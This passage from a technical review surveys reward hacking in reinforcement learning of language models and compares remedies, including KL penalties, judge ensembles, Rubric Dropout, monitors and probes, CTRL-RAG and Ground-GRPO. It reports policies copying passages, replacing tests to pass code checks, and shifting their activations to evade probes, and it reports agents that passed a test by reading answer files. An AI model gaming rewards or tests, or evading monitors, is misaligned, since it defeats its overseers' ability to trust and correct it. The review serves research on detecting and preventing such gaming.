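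Human labels contain errors too. The two annotators in that study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 on 150 sentences, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An audit can also show whether the held-out judge is still accurate on the trained model's output. Pham and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 85.5% of the original models' sentences and 90.8% of those from the models trained with ASC.

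Reviewers shouldn't know which answers come from late in training. Wang and colleagues mixed 120 answers from before, around and after the start of gaming, and hid the training step and reward. Five of the researchers marked the shortcut in each answer as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and at least three agreed on every one. But they had a definition of the shortcut, so the result doesn't show they would have discovered it themselves.

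An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can follow the detector's steps: compare high-scoring answers from early and late in training, count anything that has become more common, and read answers from the steps where it spread. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can reveal gaming but not when it began. An early trial of the detector did this and put the start at step 631 instead of 116.

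### Tuning a judge on too few cases

Developers often use human labels to improve the judge as well as to test it. If the same few cases serve both purposes, the judge will seem more accurate than it is. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. A language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The judge gave exactly the reference rating on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

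The full set includes the 15 tuning cases, so the judge must have matched the labels on about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Tuning on too few cases probably explains part of the drop. But senior engineers rated only the 15 tuning cases, and a model calibrated on their ratings labelled the rest. Some of the disagreement on those 39 could be that model's error, so we don't know how often the judge would have agreed with people on them.

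Fifteen cases would have been too few even without tuning. Twelve matches out of 15 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%, which is too wide to tell a good judge from a poor one.

Keeping some cases out of tuning helps detect gaming only if there are enough of them. Wahi's system raises a warning when results improve on the tuning cases but not on the held-out ones. Most of the held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 points. On the largest set, results improved by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement was real, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

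A fault in the scoring software can also mislead a developer. In an early version of Wahi's system, the model rewriting the judge's prompt replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software silently recorded a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt. Counting how often the software falls back on a default score would catch this, and is also useful when a judge supplies the reward in training.

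Wahi also recommends planting a canary, a test case that a system can pass only by cheating. The idea came from a contract-review test that accidentally required agents to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 cases, including the impossible one, because they had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to the files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

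A developer could add questions to a RAG system's data whose retrieved passages don't contain the answer. If the faithfulness score on these questions rises among responses that don't refuse, the judge may be scoring unsupported answers as faithful, or the policy may have learned to give supported but irrelevant facts.

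## Which changes to training limit gaming?

A developer who detects gaming can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but more training on the same reward will usually lead to the same behavior. To avoid that, the developer has to change the training by keeping the policy near its starting point, varying the scorer, acting on answers that look like gaming, or replacing the judge with a reward that is harder to fool.

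### Staying near the starting model

In its simplest form, a KL penalty has a known effect on the best policy. That policy gives an answer *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π₀(*y*) is the answer's probability under the starting model, *r*(*y*) is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. GRPO rescales the rewards, so its exact numbers differ, but the formula shows what the penalty can do.

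Suppose the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.04, a copied answer scores 0.96 and an answer in the model's own words scores 0.89. Training then multiplies the odds of the copied answer over the other by about 5.8. The penalty limits the shift toward copying but doesn't reverse it. Suppose also that the starting model uses some exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit gains 0.2 in reward. Training makes it about 150 times as likely, which is still very rare. A KL penalty should therefore work best against exploits the starting model rarely uses and worst against habits it already has.

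The experiments roughly fit this. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a judge with 1.5 billion parameters graded answers to school mathematics problems. Without a penalty, the policy soon learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and tags, which models rarely write otherwise. A KL penalty prevented most of this, and a penalty on the size of the gradient gave a better final result. But a KL penalty didn't stop the gaming that Liu and colleagues saw on general requests, and in Pham and colleagues' runs it still allowed refusals to increase.

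A strong penalty can also keep a model from unlearning its mistakes. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, training suppressed wrong answers that the checker accepted on only one problem each. Raising the penalty weight β to 0.3 stopped this suppression, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1% because the penalty held the model to its original mixture of right and wrong answers.

### Rare errors with enormous rewards

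A KL penalty can fail to prevent gaming if an exploit, even a very rare one, earns a large enough reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether the penalty works depends on how often extreme errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Adult heights are light-tailed, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one of them almost certainly owns nearly all of it.

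A policy can raise its average reward by about 1 without improving its answers by producing an answer with a reward error above *t* once in every *t* answers. The table shows how much KL divergence this requires if such errors originally had a probability of 1/*t*² (a heavy tail) or *e*^(−*t*) (a light tail).

| Size of error, *t* | How often the policy must make it | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
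|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can make its errors larger and rarer until the KL penalty almost disappears. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. Such a policy may be no better than the starting model. With a light tail this is impossible, because a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the answers.

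This extreme failure can't happen with RAGAS faithfulness, because the score never exceeds 1. GRPO gives some protection even with unbounded rewards, because a response's advantage in a group of eight can't exceed about 2.5. Kwa and colleagues also found that scores from two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed.

However, light tails guarantee good results only when errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but its scores are noisy for mediocre answers and exact for the rest. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers. They think some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. A faithfulness judge's errors also depend on what the answer contains, so a maximum score of 1 doesn't make its score safe to optimize.

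Limiting a reward can also remove information. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge losses if its developers capped the reward. A faithfulness score has a similar defect because it gives every statement equal weight.

### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls during training, the developer can keep the checkpoint from the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it had no clear advantage over stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

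It is hard to know when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting answers were better than those from a run with a KL penalty. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alternated between improving the policy and generating new rubrics from it. The signal to stop was a measure of reward polarization above 0.15. For the larger model, this measure was 0.096 and 0.054 in the first two rounds and 0.195 in the third, one round before performance collapsed.

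Early stopping adds almost no work beyond the measurements, but it can only select the best checkpoint the run has produced. If the metric is flawed, there may be no good checkpoint. Under a plain faithfulness reward, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's answers had shrunk within the first quarter of training.

### Ensembles

Several scorers used together may be harder for a policy to exploit than one. Researchers first tested this with reward models, either averaging their scores or combining them more cautiously, such as by taking the lowest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which reviews that work, reports that the cautious combinations substantially reduced the damage from gaming, especially when the training labels were noisy. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were fine-tuned from the same model. Even the more varied ensembles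 didn't eliminate gaming, because all their members shared some failures.

Averaging judges' scores reduces only the errors that differ between judges, which is also why a large panel of held-out judges may add little. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with *n* unbiased scorers, the shortfall from the best attainable quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many scorers. If the scorers share a bias, some of the shortfall remains no matter how many are used.

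*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of language models as judges during training. The policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems. The policy and three models from other families judged each solution, and the reward was the average of their log probabilities of answering "yes". The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

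An ensemble also multiplies the cost of judging, and it does nothing about metric errors such as the reward for copying.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to vary the judge's prompt. *AgentTune* (2026), a software library for training agents, picks a judge prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. If the judge scores answers separately, though, two answers to the same question may get different prompts, which adds noise to the comparison GRPO relies on. The library also caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved passages, but a policy could satisfy this rule with very little overlap.

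### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested in their medical and science runs, varies the criteria instead of the judge. At each training step, the software ignores a random share *f* of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. It keeps the same criteria for every answer in a group, so the comparison stays fair. The judge still checks the full list in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

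On average, this rewards the same answers as the full rubric. What changes is how consistently it rewards them. If *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and δₖ is how far an answer's verdict on it lies above the group's average, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over its group has

mean = (1 − *f*) Σ *w*ₖδₖ

variance = *f*(1 − *f*) Σ *w*ₖ²δₖ²

Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With half the criteria hidden, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. A template that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better across the criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

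The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over steps 400 to 600. Scores are percentages, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the held-out judge's.

| Criteria hidden | Medical: held-out score | Medical: gap | Science: held-out score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

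Rubric Dropout slowed the decline in held-out scores but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it hidden. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8 for science and 31.2 and 31.5 for medicine. A developer who can recognize the peak and stop training there would gain little from the method. It is more useful to one who can't run a held-out judge often enough to find the peak.

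Most settings were run only once, which makes the smaller gains hard to trust. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria hidden, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other. The model trained on the full rubric scored 23.2, so the gain was either 3 points or nothing. The 7-point gain on science questions is larger than this variation and more likely to be real.

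Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than using the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to define a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that varied most within a group scored lower still, at 27.0. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same shortcut. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than dropping criteria separately, but the 2.8 comes from one of two pairs of runs on the same model, and in the other pair dropping criteria separately scored 1.1 points higher.

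Rubric Dropout can't be applied directly to RAGAS faithfulness, because each answer contains different statements and a group of answers therefore has no common list of criteria to hide. Rubric Dropout would suit a reward that has a checklist of facts for each question, but even then it wouldn't discourage a habit that satisfies most of the criteria at once, such as copying a whole passage.

### Penalizing or excluding flagged answers

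A developer who already suspects a particular kind of gaming can use a monitor to detect it during training. The monitor is a separate classifier, either a language model that reads the answer or a small model, called a probe, that takes the policy's internal activations as input. When the monitor flags an answer, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward or leave the answer out of the update.

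An experiment on a coding task compared penalizing answers that a monitor flagged as cheating with excluding them from training, using three runs per setting. Qwen3-4B earned 0.5 points for correctly formatted code and 3 more for passing a set of tests, but it could replace the tests with its own. Without a monitor, the trained model cheated in this way on about 79% of problems. With a perfect monitor, it cheated on about 0% of problems when flagged answers were penalized and 0.9% when they were excluded.

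With imperfect monitors of equal accuracy, excluding flagged answers left the model about 2.3 points better at coding than penalizing them, because good answers flagged by mistake were ignored rather than discouraged. But exclusion prevented cheating less reliably: cheating exceeded 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with a penalty.

When answers flagged by the monitor are excluded from the update, the only cheating answers left are the ones it missed, and those earn the full reward. The flagged answers aren't penalized, so nothing pushes the policy away from cheating. If the monitor flags most of a batch, a few missed answers can dominate the update.

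A penalty does push the policy away, but only if it is large enough. Suppose the monitor makes random errors 10% of the time and the penalty is 3. Cheating then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability *s* earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2 + 3*s*. Cheating therefore pays on any problem the policy solves less than 20% of the time. To make it unprofitable even on problems the policy never solves, the penalty must exceed

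*G* / (2*a* − 1)

where *G* is the reward gained by cheating and *a* is the monitor's accuracy. The minimum here is 3.75 for a monitor that is right 90% of the time and 7.5 for one that is right 70% of the time. A larger penalty also does more harm to honest answers that the monitor flags by mistake.

Real monitors don't err at random, and this mattered more than their accuracy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per setting. Most runs still ended in cheating when the penalties came from an ordinary judge or from a probe trained on other tasks. Simulated monitors that made random errors 10% or 30% of the time limited cheating as well or better, even when the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. The policy had learned to cheat in ways that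 the real monitors misread. When trained against the probe, it first relied on answers that the probe already misjudged, and later its activations shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score.

Training the probe on cheating from the same task worked much better and also suppressed cheating in new runs. But the policy's activations still shifted by 0.32 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale in those runs, so longer training might have made the probe ineffective. More generally, stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also taught the policy to evade the monitor more often. Including easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, which fits the calculation above.

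In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, which is closer to question answering, the policy wrote biographies. The reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and a judge's rating of quality. The policy learned to add many facts at the expense of truth. In some settings, monitors based on lessons from the coding task reduced this behavior to its level before training.

A monitor also suppresses only the shortcuts it is designed to detect, so the policy may switch to another. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the policy switched to refusing. Assigning credit to individual sentences worked better than the copy penalty.

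### Rewarding answers that depend on the documents

*CTRL-RAG* replaces the faithfulness judge with a calculation. If an answer really comes from a document, the policy should find that answer more probable when the document is in the prompt than when it isn't. The method first calculates the log probability of the answer given all the passages. It then removes each supporting document in turn and repeats the calculation. The difference for the document that matters most is

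*E* = log *P*(answer | all passages) − log *P*(answer | passages without that document)

and the reward is *E*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. If *E* is 1 or less, the reward is 0.

If the policy gives the name Nolan a probability of 0.9 with the *Oppenheimer* passage and 0.6 without it, the name contributes log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, which isn't enough for a reward unless the other words add to it. If the film were obscure and the policy gave its director's name a probability of only 0.001 without the passage, the name would contribute 6.8. The reward therefore measures how much the answer depends on the document, and a supported answer that the model already knew may get no reward.

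The method needs labels showing which documents support the answer. The main version also needs the correct answer, because a document may be wrong. This version rescales the reward to between 0 and 1 within each group, then sets it to 0 if the answer is incorrect.

*CTRL-RAG* trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on seven datasets. The 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning averaged 81.6% accuracy before reinforcement learning, 83.6% with a reward for correctness alone, 83.8% with the document reward alone and 85.0% with the two rewards multiplied together. On PRGB, which replaces facts with placeholders so that a model can't answer from memory, the figures in the same order were 84.7%, 86.7%, 88.1% and 89.4%.

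Without a correction for length, the model learned to game the reward by writing long, repetitive answers up to the maximum length, because every token that depends on a document adds to *E*. Dividing *E* by *T*, the number of tokens in the answer, stopped answers from growing but also hindered learning, so *CTRL-RAG* divides by √*T* instead. This reduces the incentive to write long answers but doesn't remove it. If every copied token adds the same amount to *E*, copying four times as much text still doubles the reward.

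Copying is probably the main remaining weakness. A passage's exact wording is much more probable with the passage than without it, so a copied sentence should score very well. The correctness test wouldn't prevent this, because it only checks whether the reference answer appears somewhere in the response. The published tests measure accuracy but not copying, so they can't show whether copying increased.

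A policy could also raise *E* by making its answers less probable without the document instead of more probable with it. During training, the probability without the document kept falling after the probability with it had leveled off. But accuracy without documents stayed about the same, so training doesn't seem to have erased the model's knowledge.

The extra probability calculations slow training. With a KL penalty, training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty weights tried, from 0.01 to 0.05. The reward also penalizes a policy for correctly contradicting a mistaken document.

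### Rewarding answers, citations and refusals by rule

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) proposes Ground-GRPO, which computes rewards with fixed rules where possible. The policy answers in statements with citations. A statement earns 0.5 if it contains a correct answer word for word, plus 0.5 if its citation supports it or minus 0.5 if not. A small inference model checks the citations, so this part of the reward still depends on a model rather than a fixed rule.

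In the reward used by Sim and colleagues, a refusal earns up to 1 when the documents don't contain the answer and nothing when they do. The software recognizes refusals by their similarity to a standard sentence. Attempting a question that the documents answer earns 0.5, in addition to any credit for correct statements. Sim and colleagues trained first on 300 answerable questions and then on 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. This worked better than training only on the 3,000.

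On a score that averages the quality of answers, refusals and citations, Ground-GRPO produced an average gain of 11.5 points for models that reason before answering and 7.0 points for those that don't. The score measures the same qualities as the reward, so some of the gain may not reflect better answers. On ExpertQA, which the models hadn't trained on, the score of Qwen3-8B with reasoning rose from 42.2 to 52.6, but that of Llama-3.1-8B without reasoning fell from 39.6 to 30.2.

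That Llama model had learned to answer everything. On the three main test sets it had originally attempted only 1% to 4% of the questions, and after training it attempted all of them. On one of these sets, ELI5, the documents contained the answer to only 207 of 1,000 questions. The rules help explain this. If the documents contain the answer with probability *p*, and correct, cited statements would earn a total of *C*, attempting an answer pays when

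*p*(0.5 + *C*) > 1 − *p*

or *p* > 1/(1.5 + *C*). With one correct statement to find, *C* is 1 and guessing pays above a 40% chance. With three, it pays above 22%. A reward for correct answers can therefore outweigh one for justified refusals, especially on questions with many answers.

Other models became too cautious. When Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO to models already trained on GPT-4's answers, they often gave only one or two confident answers even when the documents contained more.

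A policy could also exploit the rules directly by giving evasive replies that don't resemble the standard refusal. Such a reply counts as an attempt, so it earns 0.5 whenever the question is answerable. The rules suit questions with short, known answers much better than those that call for an explanation. Like *CTRL-RAG*, the method needs labeled data.

### The remedies compared

The evidence in this table comes from different tasks and models, so it doesn't rank the remedies.

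| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exploits that the starting model rarely uses | Mixed; prevented most gaming of one small judge but not of Liu and colleagues' judges | Can hold back real improvement; weak against existing habits |
| Early stopping | Quality that rises and then falls | Beat a KL penalty in one comparison | Needs a reliable signal; no help if quality falls from the start |
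| Ensemble of judges | Errors that differ between judges | Good for noisy reward models; four language-model judges only smoothed the reward | More judging; shared errors remain |
| Rubric Dropout | Templates that satisfy a few criteria | Late held-out scores up 2 to 7 points for the largest model, mostly from single runs | Almost no extra computation; slows the decline without stopping it |
| Penalizing flagged answers | A known kind of gaming | Worked with accurate monitors; failed in most of Wong and colleagues' runs with ordinary ones | Harms honest answers flagged by mistake; can teach evasion |
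| Excluding flagged answers | A known kind of gaming | Worked with a perfect monitor; more outbreaks than penalties with imperfect ones | Missed answers keep their full reward |
| *CTRL-RAG* | Answers from memory instead of the documents | Average accuracy up 1.4 points over a correctness reward for the 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning | Labels and extra computation; probably favors copying |
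| Ground-GRPO | Wrong answers, bad citations and unjustified refusals | Large gains for reasoning models, mixed results for others | Labels; can encourage answering everything |
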